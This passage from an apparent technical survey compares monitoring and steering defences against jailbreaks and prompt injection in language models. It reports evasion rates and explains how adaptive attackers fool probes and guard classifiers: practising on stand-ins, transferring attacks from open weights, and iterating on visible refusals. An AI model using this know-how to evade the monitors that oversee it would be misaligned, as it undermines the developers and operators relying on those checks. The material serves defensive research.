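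A more even test comes from Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, who adapted one attack to both kinds of monitor. The attacker practised on a stand-in, which was a smaller guard model for the two text guards and a separately trained probe for the probe. The guards read the model's answers, so the test concerns text classifiers in general more than input filters. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate:

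| Monitor | Attack not adapted to it | Attack adapted through a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | 75% | 93% |

The probe missed fewer harmful answers than the guards under the static attack but more under the adaptive one. The guards did slightly better against the adaptive attack than the static one, perhaps because the adaptive attack was tuned on a stand-in that didn't copy them exactly. Neither kind of monitor was much use against either attack.

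### What the attacker can see

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter or a probe, so these safeguards matter only when a provider runs the model. Open weights still help people who attack such a provider, because they can practise on their own copy. Keeping the probe's weights secret then gives little protection. An attacker who had never seen the probe in the table above still evaded it, because a second probe trained on the same model was similar enough for the same attack to work on both.

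Attackers find it harder to practise on a closed model. Kramár and colleagues note that Google has added probes to its production Gemini services. Outsiders can still develop an attack on another model and hope it transfers. Aremu and colleagues prepared attacks on a Mistral model and sent them to an unmonitored Qwen model, where 12% to 32% of the attacks still obtained harmful answers.

If the service visibly refuses flagged requests, the attacker can see which attempts have failed. The attacker cannot tell from a refusal whether the model, a text filter or a probe caused it, but can keep adjusting the request until something works. The provider can also see the failed attempts and may limit or close the account. This applies equally to text filters and probes.

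With silent flags, the service answers as usual and records the exchange for later review. The attacker can't tell from the replies which attempts the monitor caught, so they can't use repeated attempts to learn how to evade it. However, silent flags don't block harmful answers. They can expose someone who needs many answers over several weeks, but they come too late if a single answer is enough to do harm.

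### Reading many layers

An attack that hides a signal at one layer may leave it visible at another. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* found that earlier signs of refusal often survive attacks that suppress the final one. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues used this idea to build a detector called Sentinel. They trained a probe at every layer and looked for layers whose probes responded differently to various disguises. Sentinel combines the activations from five to eight of these layers in one small classifier.

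The adaptive attacker knew the layers, the probes and the thresholds. The attack always succeeded against a version of the detector that read a single layer, taking 13 steps on average, but it succeeded at most 58% of the time against the full detector. Liu and colleagues found that changes which lowered the score at one layer often raised it at another, so the attack stalled.

This is a clear improvement, but it does not support their conclusion that the design makes white-box attacks practically infeasible. Their abstract claims over 94% accuracy under adversarial attack, but that figure must come from easier tests. The 58% seems to count every prompt that fooled the detector, whether or not the model then answered harmfully, so attacks that also produced a harmful answer may have been rarer. In a further test, the attacker also had to keep the activations close to those of a refusal, and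 failed consistently. A real attacker could ignore that requirement, so the failure is weak evidence of Sentinel's strength.

Sentinel adds about 50 milliseconds per prompt. Training takes under 20 minutes, even for a model with 72 billion parameters. However, Sentinel was trained on 1,000 sexual texts and 1,000 descriptions of home scenes, a narrow basis for detecting other kinds of harm.

### Tracking a prompt from layer to layer

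Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), a method from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, looks at how a prompt's position changes as it passes through the model. It stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it sorts these 1,600 prompts by their distance from the new prompt and records

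r_ℓ = the position of the nearest harmless prompt at layer ℓ

If the three nearest prompts are harmful and the fourth is harmless, r_ℓ is 4. A harmless request might produce the sequence 1, 1, 2, 1 over four layers, while a jailbreak might produce 4, 9, 6, 1 because it resembles harmful prompts at first and harmless ones later. In practice, MTK averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts. A second program is trained only on sequences from harmless prompts and flags unusual sequences, so MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks.

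Zhang and colleagues attacked MTK and four other detectors that use a model's internals, adapting the attack to each. They calculated evasion as

evasion rate = A × (1 − R)

where A is the share of attacks that jailbroke the model and R is the detector's recall. Against MTK on Llama 2, this gives 0.72 × (1 − 0.76), or 17%. The thresholds were set for a false positive rate of about 5%:

| Detector | Evasion rate, Llama 2 7B | Evasion rate, Vicuna 7B |
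|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 17% | 13% |

The attacker also faced a trade-off between avoiding detection and jailbreaking the model. As one version of the attack put more weight on avoiding detection, its jailbreak success rate fell from 75% to 30% and then to zero. Another version kept a success rate of at least 54% throughout, but MTK caught 71% to 95% of its prompts.

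The multiplied rates should be treated with caution because they assume that MTK misses successful and failed jailbreaks equally often. In one setting, 38% of attacks jailbroke the model and MTK missed 48%, which suggests that 18% of attacks both succeeded and escaped detection. If the misses were mostly successful jailbreaks, the true figure could be as high as 38%, unless Zhang and colleagues measured recall only on successful jailbreaks.

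Second, positions in a sorted list change in jumps, so the attacker couldn't calculate directly how to improve them and had to use a smooth approximation. A closer approximation might make the attack more effective. The 2024 version of *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* left another detector untested because it had the same property, but predicted that a suitable approximation would make that detector vulnerable too.

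MTK needs activations from every layer, though it was faster than most of the detectors it was compared with. Using only the deeper half of the layers roughly halves the computation, with some loss of accuracy. MTK flagged 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but its stored examples included 200 prompts from the same collection. Its 5% false positive rate on ordinary prompts is too high for a service that blocks whatever it flags. The adaptive test included no text classifiers, so MTK's lead is only over other latent-space methods.

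Detectors that monitor activations while the model writes its answer have a mixed record. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports a 95% detection rate but lists adaptive attackers with full access as an open problem. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) did test attacks adapted to its probe. The probe caught 65% of them on a Llama model, where 30% still succeeded, and none on a Mistral model. In another test on Llama, it stopped every attack, but only by blocking every answer of the same form, including harmless ones.

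### Training the model to see through disguises

A developer can also change the model so that a disguise has less effect on its activations. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, pair a plain request with a disguised version of it. They then fine-tune the model to minimise

loss = Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_old(plain)‖²

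The sum covers every layer and the tokens that the two prompts share just before the answer, usually about six formatting tokens. h_old comes from an unchanged copy of the model. Since the original model usually refuses the plain request, the trained model learns to refuse the disguised one too. For prompt injection, the plain version is the same task without the injected instruction, so the model learns to ignore the injection. Training on harmless prompts with the same loss helps preserve normal behaviour.

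The comparison method, output-level consistency training, teaches the model to give the same answer to both versions without constraining its activations. Shah and colleagues tested both methods on five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. For each defended model, they trained another language model to attack it, rewarding successful attempts. Without a defence, these attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Activation consistency training reduced jailbreak success to almost zero on three of the five models, and the output-level method was much less reliable.

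Results on prompt injection were weaker. Neither method withstood attack on a small Gemma 4 model. On Phi-4-reasoning, the output-level method resisted the attacker better, but the model became much worse at its ordinary tasks. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the output-level method did better in one static benchmark, where 4.4% of attacks succeeded against it and 29.6% against the activation method. Under adaptive attack the ranking reversed, with 57.4% of attacks succeeding against the output-level method and 37.0% against the activation method.

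Activation consistency training adds no computation when the model runs. After training against jailbreaks, the models scored a few points lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The method protects the model's behaviour without a separate monitor, so these results don't show whether it would also make a probe harder to evade.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training a model against probes that the researchers kept updating as the model changed. This made the model more resistant to two kinds of attack, even though the training included no attacks. The researchers considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's measured performance.

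### Varied and secret monitors

A provider can run several different monitors in the hope that evading one makes an attacker easier for another to detect. *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation* (2025) found this pattern in models trained to evade detection. When Llama 3 learned to evade a non-linear detector, the accuracy of a linear one rose from 33.6% to 100%. The combined system kept an average accuracy of 89.8%, while the comparison methods fell below 10%.

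Using a variety of monitors helps less when the attacker anticipates it. In the 2024 version of *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, an attacker who controlled the model's training fooled a whole set of monitors at once. An ordinary user can't retrain the model, so both studies concern a more powerful attacker than most services face. Running several monitors takes little extra compute if they are probes, but much more if they are guard models. False alarms also add up if any one monitor can block a request.

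Aremu and colleagues tried to make the monitor unpredictable instead. In their method, activation watermarking, a secret key determines a random direction w at certain layers. They fine-tune the model so that its activations point along w when it writes something harmful and away from w otherwise. The monitor then measures

similarity = (w · h) / (‖w‖ ‖h‖)

and averages it over the answer, with more weight on later tokens. An attacker can copy the whole procedure but has to guess the key. Because the provider chooses the direction, training another probe on the original model won't reveal it.

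Attacks prepared against one key evaded a monitor with a different key 37% of the time on average, compared with at least 79% for the monitors without a key. Preparing attacks against four keys at once did not help. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four, and six of those also evaded a fifth.

The 37% figure overstates the method's strength. The same kind of attack evaded the watermark 68% of the time when the attacker didn't adapt to it. Adapting to the wrong key therefore worked less well than not adapting, and a sensible attacker wouldn't do it. The fairer comparison is 68% for the watermark against 93% for the ordinary probe under its adapted attack.

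That difference would still matter to a service that flags silently. If misses were independent, an attacker who needed five harmful answers would avoid every flag about 70% of the time against the ordinary probe and 15% against the watermark. Detection needs no second model, but fine-tuning slightly lowered scores on most benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points on a coding test. Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who could query the monitor, so the results may not apply to a service whose refusals show when it has flagged something.

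## Steering the model instead of screening its inputs

The third dispute is whether steering is harder to evade than detecting and blocking. Always-on steering gives an attacker no detector to fool, but many steering methods use a gate to decide when to steer, so their resistance to evasion depends largely on how well the gate works.

### Steering behind a gate

The method in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, known as CAST, uses two directions. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal, and the condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that the model should refuse. The rule is

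h′ = h + αv if the gate score is above θ

h′ = h otherwise

where α is the strength of the push and θ is the threshold. The gate score measures how closely the activation h lines up with c. Once the gate opens, the system keeps adding v for the rest of the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 0.30. A request that scores 0.35 gets the full push towards refusal. If the user rewords it and it then scores 0.28, the model processes it as if there were no defence. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would cover the rewording, but it would also push the model towards refusing a harmless request that scores 0.26. The operator of a probe with the same scores would face the same tradeoff.

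The gate can also pick up surface patterns in the text, as a probe can. To find c, the CAST researchers compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories with randomly chosen instructions from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues used Alpaca as their harmless set too, and their probes learned to detect phrasing as well as harm.

Gated steering can also fail after the gate opens, because the steering may be too weak to stop the harmful answer. A blocked prompt never gets an answer, so with the same gate, steering can't be harder to evade than blocking. False alarms may do less damage with steering, though, since a moderately steered model may still answer a harmless question.

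### A matrix in place of the threshold

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, object that conditional steering depends on hand-made rules with little theory behind them. Their method computes a different steering vector for each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength, and Δ is a matrix learned from examples. Δ should map the activations of harmless prompts to roughly zero and those of harmful prompts to the refusal direction r.

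The researchers first collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions in which these activations have no component, which together form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation h that lies in the null space and deletes the rest, so Ph is zero for every harmless example. They then set Δ = MP and choose M by least squares so that MPh is close to r for the harmful examples. A penalty on large values keeps M from fitting those examples too closely.

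In a model whose activations have three numbers, suppose harmless prompts use only the first two. P then keeps the third number and deletes the others. If r is (0, 2, 0) and a typical harmful prompt has a third number of 4, Δ can multiply the third number by 0.5 and put the result in second place:

| Prompt | Activation h | Steering vector Δh |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Harmful | (1, 2, 4) | (0, 2, 0) |
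| Harmful, reworded | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0) |
| Unlike either training set | (1, 2, −4) | (0, −2, 0) |

The reworded prompt still gets a quarter of the push, where a threshold might have given it none. Protection fades as the activation approaches the harmless ones instead of stopping at a fixed score. As the last row shows, using a matrix has the side effect of pushing an activation away from refusal when it differs from the harmless ones in the opposite direction.

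Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer resisted a range of jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods and largely preserved the model's general abilities. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which sets steering strength separately for each token, reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than AlphaSteer on three models. AlphaSteer did worst on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each comparison comes from the developers of the method that did better.

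### Harmful inputs among the harmless ones

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* makes a general argument against such gates. If a defence intervenes only when an activation falls outside a reference region for harmless activations, it does nothing about an input whose activation lies inside that region, whatever the model goes on to write. Checking again at every new token doesn't help as long as the activations stay inside the region.

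For AlphaSteer, this follows from the equation. If Ph is zero, then MPh is zero for every M, so training M better cannot help. The paper also applies the argument to CAST, but CAST's gate for harmful prompts measures closeness to harmful activations, so it has the opposite problem and misses any input that does not resemble the harmful examples. CAST can also use a reversed rule, such as refusing everything that isn't about legal advice, and the original argument does apply to that rule.

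The argument shows what happens if a harmful input's activations fall among those of harmless inputs, but not that an attacker can achieve this and still get a useful answer. This is plausible because obfuscated activations fooled probes while the model behaved harmfully, and because CIFR's probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones along many directions. The argument also covers only a gate at a single layer. An attacker facing gates at several layers has to get past all of them.

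According to the paper's November 2026 version, errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including those for its probe. The tests of that probe against adapted attacks therefore no longer count as evidence, but the argument does not depend on the paper's experiments.

### Always-on steering of tool results

The closest direct comparison of steering with text filters concerns indirect prompt injection against AI agents, which retrieve emails, web pages and other material through software tools. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a defence that steers every token of every tool result. The system has to identify which text came from a tool, but not judge whether that text contains an attack.

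This is possible because an agent should normally treat retrieved text as information, not instructions, so the same steering can be applied to all of it. But a user's prompt is supposed to contain instructions, and most of them are harmless, so the results for CounterSteer don't directly apply to harmful requests from users.

At a few chosen layers, CounterSteer replaces the activation h of each tool-result token with

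h′ = ‖h‖ × (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

The unit vector d points in the direction that makes the model treat text as an instruction to follow. σ measures how much activations normally vary along d, and α sets the steering strength. The rest of the formula restores the original length of h.

For example, if h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, subtracting ασd from h gives (0, 4). Restoring the original length of 5 gives (0, 5), so nothing remains along d. The same steps move a harmless token from (0, 5) to about (−2.6, 4.3). CounterSteer therefore changes harmless tokens too, which can make the agent worse at its work.

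Finding d takes five steps for each model:

1. Russinovich builds pairs of episodes that differ in features such as how much authority the embedded instruction claims, and records whether the model follows it.
2. The candidate direction at each layer is the average activation when the model follows the instruction minus the average when it resists.
3. He ranks candidates by whether separate parts of the data yield the same direction, and by how well they distinguish the two outcomes at a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.
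4. He then steers with each remaining candidate. Subtracting it must make the model follow fewer injected instructions, adding it must make the model follow more, and the model must keep acting in both cases.
5. He refits the successful direction on the full set of examples and fixes its layers and strength.

One direction cleanly separated attacks from other episodes but failed the fourth step. Attacks succeeded 29.9% of the time with steering along it and 30.3% without. A direction that works well in a probe can thus be useless for steering. One of the five models, Gemma 4 31B, could not complete the fourth step in full because it already followed every injected instruction, so its attack success rate could not rise.

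AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do office-style tasks while some tool results contain injections. On its fixed attacks, CounterSteer reduced the attack success rate from 10–49%, depending on the model, to 0.6–7.9%. When there was no attack, agents with CounterSteer completed 93–100% as many tasks as they did without it.

Steering reduced performance more when the agent had to reason closely about steered text. Russinovich tested this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by putting exam questions inside tool results. Results on school mathematics did not change, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 percentage points and a score for following instructions fell by 15.2. Two random directions of the same size reduced usefulness on AgentDojo even more than d did, so much of the loss seems to come from the size of the change rather than its direction.

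### CounterSteer and text filters under the same attacker

Russinovich ran three text filters on the same tasks. All are trained classifiers that check each tool result and remove it if they detect an injection. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b against AgentDojo's fixed attacks:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Usefulness kept, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
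| None | 48.3% | 100% | 55.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 20.5% | 100% | 31.1% |
| DeBERTa detector | 3.4% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 10.6% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 71.6% |

The last column shows a practical advantage of steering. CounterSteer leaves the text of a tool result in place. When a filter removes the result, the agent also loses the legitimate information in it and often can't finish the task.

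He then used AutoDojo, an automated attacker that adapts its injections to the agent with the defence running. After six rounds, its success rate against gpt-oss-20b was 67.3% with no defence and 17.5% with CounterSteer. For Qwen3-30B, the rates were 73.0% and 18.8%. With Prompt Guard 2, the strongest filter that preserved the agent's usefulness, the attacker's success rate ended near the undefended rate. The two stricter filters blocked almost all attacks in some types of task and did about as well as CounterSteer in banking tasks, but they cut the agent's usefulness by about half.

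Adapting the attacks helped little against CounterSteer. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo's initial fixed attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time, and six rounds of adaptation added only 2.8 percentage points. Adaptation added about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defences. This supports the view that a defence without a detector gives an attacker less to target, although a longer attack might still defeat CounterSteer.

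Secrecy does not seem to explain the result either. In a separate test, attackers who had the exact steering direction and strength succeeded in 2 of 52 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

An intervention triggered by a probe can fail even when the probe correctly detects an injection. AGRI, for example, responds to a detection by inserting a warning into the model's reasoning. Under adaptive attack, the probe often fired and AGRI inserted its warning, but the agent still obeyed the injection. AGRI held AutoDojo's success rate to 14.3% on gpt-oss-20b, slightly better than CounterSteer, but reduced usefulness by 22%.

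These results are strong evidence that always-on steering works better than small text classifiers on this task. They are weaker evidence about text filters in general, because Russinovich did not test a capable prompted classifier, which in earlier comparisons caught far more disguised requests than small classifiers did. The ranking also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B completed only about a quarter of the tasks even without an attack, so false alarms could disrupt few successful runs. On that model, PIGuard held the fixed attacks to a 0.6% success rate, compared with 5.0% for CounterSteer, and kept 92% of the agent's usefulness.

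### Altered arguments in legitimate calls

CounterSteer works best when an injection tries to make the agent call a tool that the user didn't ask for. It is much weaker when the agent makes the right call but the attacker changes one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. In an adaptive test on gpt-oss-20b with 18 samples of each kind, the attacker found a successful injection for 3 samples of the first kind and 13 of the second. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on all 18 samples of the second kind. CounterSteer still cut the success rate of individual attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%.

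SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to ignore injected instructions, failed on only 1 of the 18 samples. It kept about 90% of the agent's usefulness, close to CounterSteer's figure. The comparison favours SecAlign somewhat, because its training data included the injection families the attacker used. SecAlign also requires the operator to change the model's weights, which CounterSteer does not.

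Russinovich used probes to look for the cause of the weakness. Probes on the injected text were barely better than chance at predicting whether the agent would use the attacker's argument, with an AUC of 0.527. Probes on the activations when the agent wrote the argument reached 0.824 to 0.903. The decision seems to form during the model's reasoning, after it has read the tool result. If so, a probe that reads only the input would have the same blind spot as CounterSteer. Adding steering while the model writes didn't help. With it, 4 of 65 attacks succeeded, compared with 5 without it.

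CounterSteer also offers no protection when the user tells the agent to follow the instructions in a document, because it is then reasonable to treat the retrieved text as instructions. In the main AgentDojo run on gpt-oss-20b, every attack that got past CounterSteer was of this type. Russinovich recommends a separate system that checks where the arguments in a tool call came from.

### Steering defences against jailbreaks

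For harmful requests from users, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, compared their own method with five steering defences on seven families of published jailbreaks. Each cell in the table shows the share of jailbreaks stopped, followed by the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model refused:

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% / 5.6% | 41.4% / 5.0% | 30.3% / 13.7% |
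| CAST | 63.4% / 5.0% | 42.0% / 4.4% | 34.1% / 18.1% |
| Surgical | 75.7% / 17.6% | 40.0% / 4.8% | 79.0% / 9.4% |
| InferAligner | 71.9% / 19.5% | 65.9% / 6.6% | 70.7% / 25.6% |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6% / 8.6% | 69.6% / 6.8% | 41.6% / 16.7% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 2.1% | 91.7% / 8.9% | 85.9% / 7.2% |
| TERM | 97.0% / 1.4% | 98.4% / 0.6% | 89.3% / 6.8% |

CAST stopped none of the cipher attacks on any of the three models. A gate fitted to plain text would be expected to miss them, and CIFR's probe also did poorly when trained only on plain text. But the figures don't show how often the gate triggered steering, and even when it did, the steering may have been too weak in some cases. On Qwen, CAST stopped barely more attacks than no defence, which could also mean that its settings suited that model badly.

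TERM itself does not push activations in a fixed direction. While the model writes, it measures how widely a layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens and compares this with the spread at the end of the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse for several tokens, TERM weakens the layer's contribution to the residual stream:

output = input + ω × update, with ω = 1 − βC, but never below −1

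C rises with the duration and size of the deviation, and β sets how strongly TERM reacts. If βC is 0.3, the layer adds 70% of its normal update. If βC is 1.5, ω is −0.5 and the layer subtracts half of its normal update.

TERM avoids a sharp threshold but still relies on a signal that separates harmful from harmless inputs. When Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with the prompt, the model refused 78% of the harmless prompts. An attacker might therefore look for inputs that keep the signal low. Dang and colleagues leave testing against adaptive attacks to future work, so the high scores in the table measure resistance only to known jailbreaks. The benefit was also much smaller on some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where TERM raised the share of jailbreaks stopped from 66.7% to 68.4%.

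### Sparse features and a moderation filter

None of the defences in that table is a text filter, but *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with one, OpenAI's moderation service. The paper's method, CC-Delta, starts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is meant to stand for something more specific than a single number in the original vector does.

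To choose features, the researchers compared the activations of the same harmful request alone and inside a jailbreak template. They looked only at the tokens of the request itself and kept features that shifted consistently when the template was present. Steering then reverses the shift. Once they have fixed the features and the strength, the calculation reduces to adding one constant vector:

h′ = h + v

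CC-Delta is therefore always-on steering, and harmless prompts get the same push as harmful ones.

Its effect on safety depends on how much loss of quality the operator accepts. The researchers tested general knowledge, instruction following and fluency, and chose the safest setting that kept the loss on every test within a limit. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the model's answers. The table shows scores on twelve published jailbreaks:

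| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, loss up to 10 points | Moderation service on inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

They then used an attack that revises its prompts according to the model's responses:

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, loss up to 10 points | CC-Delta, loss up to 25 points | Moderation service on inputs |
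|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 67.5 | 39.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 34.1 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 62.9 | 39.4 |

When the researchers allowed only a small loss of quality, the text filter was safer on all four models in both tests. Under the adaptive attack, CC-Delta overtook it on three models, but only when they allowed losses of up to 25 points. Steering can reach higher safety scores than the filter, as Assogba and colleagues emphasise. At the highest settings, however, the safety score was about 99 while fluency fell from nearly 100 to 20 or below, and the safety measure counts gibberish as safe.

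The comparison also has flaws in how it evaluates the filter. The researchers counted no loss of quality for the moderation service because it leaves the model unchanged, but this ignores the harmless requests the service blocks. It is also unclear whether the attacker could react to the filter's decisions. If not, the filter faced an easier test than the steered model.

CC-Delta improved on ordinary steering for Llama. With losses of up to 10 points, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score on the published jailbreaks to 74.1, while steering the original activations with an average difference left it at 67.4, almost the same as without a defence. On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods were nearly equal.

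### Steering compared with defensive prompts

An operator can also try to control a model by adding instructions to its prompt. These reach the model in the same form as the user's text, and a user can write something that contradicts them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) gives an example in which such a contradiction overrode a prompt but not steering.

They wanted to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. When their system flags a customer as a possible distiller, it makes the model write in a style that is hard to learn from, such as dense jargon. They tested two ways of producing the jargon, an instruction and steering. In both cases they added a second instruction to ignore any request for jargon and use plain English. The model that had been instructed to write jargon switched to plain English, but the steered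 model kept writing jargon.

The explanation lies in where the steering happens. At each steered token, the system computes

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

where v is the style direction and α‖h‖ scales it to the size of the activation. The user can write text that changes h, but cannot edit v or α. No instruction can tell the system to skip the addition, because the system carries it out in code and not in response to the text.

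The user's text can still offset the steering. If steering adds 3 units along a direction and the user's prompt moves the activation by −3 along it, the two cancel. The result in *Antidistillation is Cheap* is also a single example about writing style, not a test with harmful requests. The defence steers answers only for customers whom a separate detector has flagged. In a simulation of imperfect detection, steering half or fewer of the answers barely hindered the competitor's training, so a customer who usually escapes the detector has little reason to attack the steering.

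In CounterSteer's broader tests, Russinovich tried three defensive prompts with gpt-oss-20b, including one that marks retrieved text as untrusted. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 27% to 42% of the time against these prompts, compared with 9.1% against CounterSteer, and all three prompts failed against AutoDojo. Steering's advantage over prompts is less consistent for published jailbreaks. In tests by Assogba and colleagues, a short reminder to behave responsibly raised Llama's safety score from 67.5 to 77.3 with no measurable loss of quality. CC-Delta reached 74.1 and reduced quality by up to 10 points, although it beat the reminder on the other three models.

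## Using probes and text classifiers together

A developer can run a probe and a text classifier on the same request, so that an attack has to get past both. In the Gemini study, the probe caught more of the known jailbreaks and the prompted model caught more of the narratives, so a combination could catch more than either alone. For those who favor combining detectors, each one's miss rate matters less than how often both miss the same attack.

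### How often both detectors miss

Suppose the probe misses a share m1 of attacks and the text classifier misses a share m2. If the misses are unrelated, both detectors miss m1 × m2 of the attacks. In practice the misses probably overlap, because some requests are hard for any detector to recognise. The correlation ρ measures this overlap. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the detectors miss exactly the same attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is

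both miss = m1·m2 + ρ·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

A yes-or-no outcome with probability m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), so the second term is the covariance between the two kinds of miss. For two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09, which gives these results:

| ρ | Both miss | Chance of passing the second detector after passing the first | Chance that at least one of ten attempts passes both |
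|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% | 31% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 65% |

Even a modest correlation lets nearly four times as many attacks through as no correlation. The last column assumes the ten attempts are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure would succeed more often than it shows.

ρ cannot reach 1 when the two detectors have different miss rates, because the inputs that both miss cannot outnumber those that the better one misses. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42.46% of the narratives, and prompted Flash missed 20.65%. If those misses were independent, 8.8% of the narratives would get past both. If the probe also missed everything that Flash missed, 20.65% would get past both, and adding the probe would catch no more narratives.

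The correlation also depends on the attacker. In the September 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, an attack on a probe barely affected a text classifier, so a second detector would have helped. But an attacker who knows about both detectors would look for inputs that fool them both.

### The cost in false alarms

If either detector can block a request, the false positive rate is

either flags = f1 + f2 − (share that both flag)

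where f1 and f2 are the separate false positive rates. Two detectors that each flag 0.1% of harmless prompts together flag between 0.1% and 0.2%. On a million harmless prompts, that could mean 2,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

To bring the total back to 0.1%, the operator might set each detector to flag 0.05%, but then each one misses more attacks. If the stricter thresholds raise both miss rates from 10% to 15%, then at ρ = 0.3, 6.1% of attacks get past both detectors, compared with 10% for a single detector at the old threshold. At ρ = 0.6, 9.9% get past both, so adding the second detector barely helps.

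An operator could instead block only what both detectors flag. This reduces false alarms but lets an attack through if either detector misses it. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and ρ = 0.3, 16.3% of attacks get through. The operator could also combine the two scores before applying a threshold, so that two moderately suspicious scores can together trigger a block. Anthropic chose this option for requests that its probe flags.

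### From separate filters to exchange classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues began with two text classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer alone. Human testers got past them with attacks whose harm was clear only from the prompt and answer together. The researchers therefore replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the answer in batches as the model generates it, using the prompt as context. It can stop an answer partway through.

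The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But it was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the system needed 50% more computation.

To reduce compute, the researchers built a cascade of two text classifiers. A small one checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and about three times the size. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so replacing it with a probe would save most of the cascade's compute.

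### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

The probe is linear and uses the activations from all layers of the protected model, joined into one long vector. It scores every token because it has to classify an answer before the model finishes it. But the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may open with the same words, and ordinary training would then push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on those words, even though they are harmless.

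Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first was to average the scores of neighbouring tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) × Σ (w · h_(t−k) + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

Here h_t is the vector for token t, w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and M is the number of tokens in the average. Averaging means that a single odd token has little effect. The best value of M was about 16, and much shorter or longer averages did worse. In use, the probe keeps a moving average instead, so it stores only one number between tokens.

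The second change was to weight the training loss towards the tokens with the highest scores:

loss = Σ a_t × CE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t))

a_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The cross-entropy, CE, penalizes the probe more when it gives the correct label a lower probability. The second formula sums over all scored positions s in the exchange. The researchers set τ, which controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high scores, to 1.

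Suppose an exchange has three scored positions, with averages of −3, −3 and 4. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so almost the whole loss comes from the last position:

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.04 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.37 | 4.01 |

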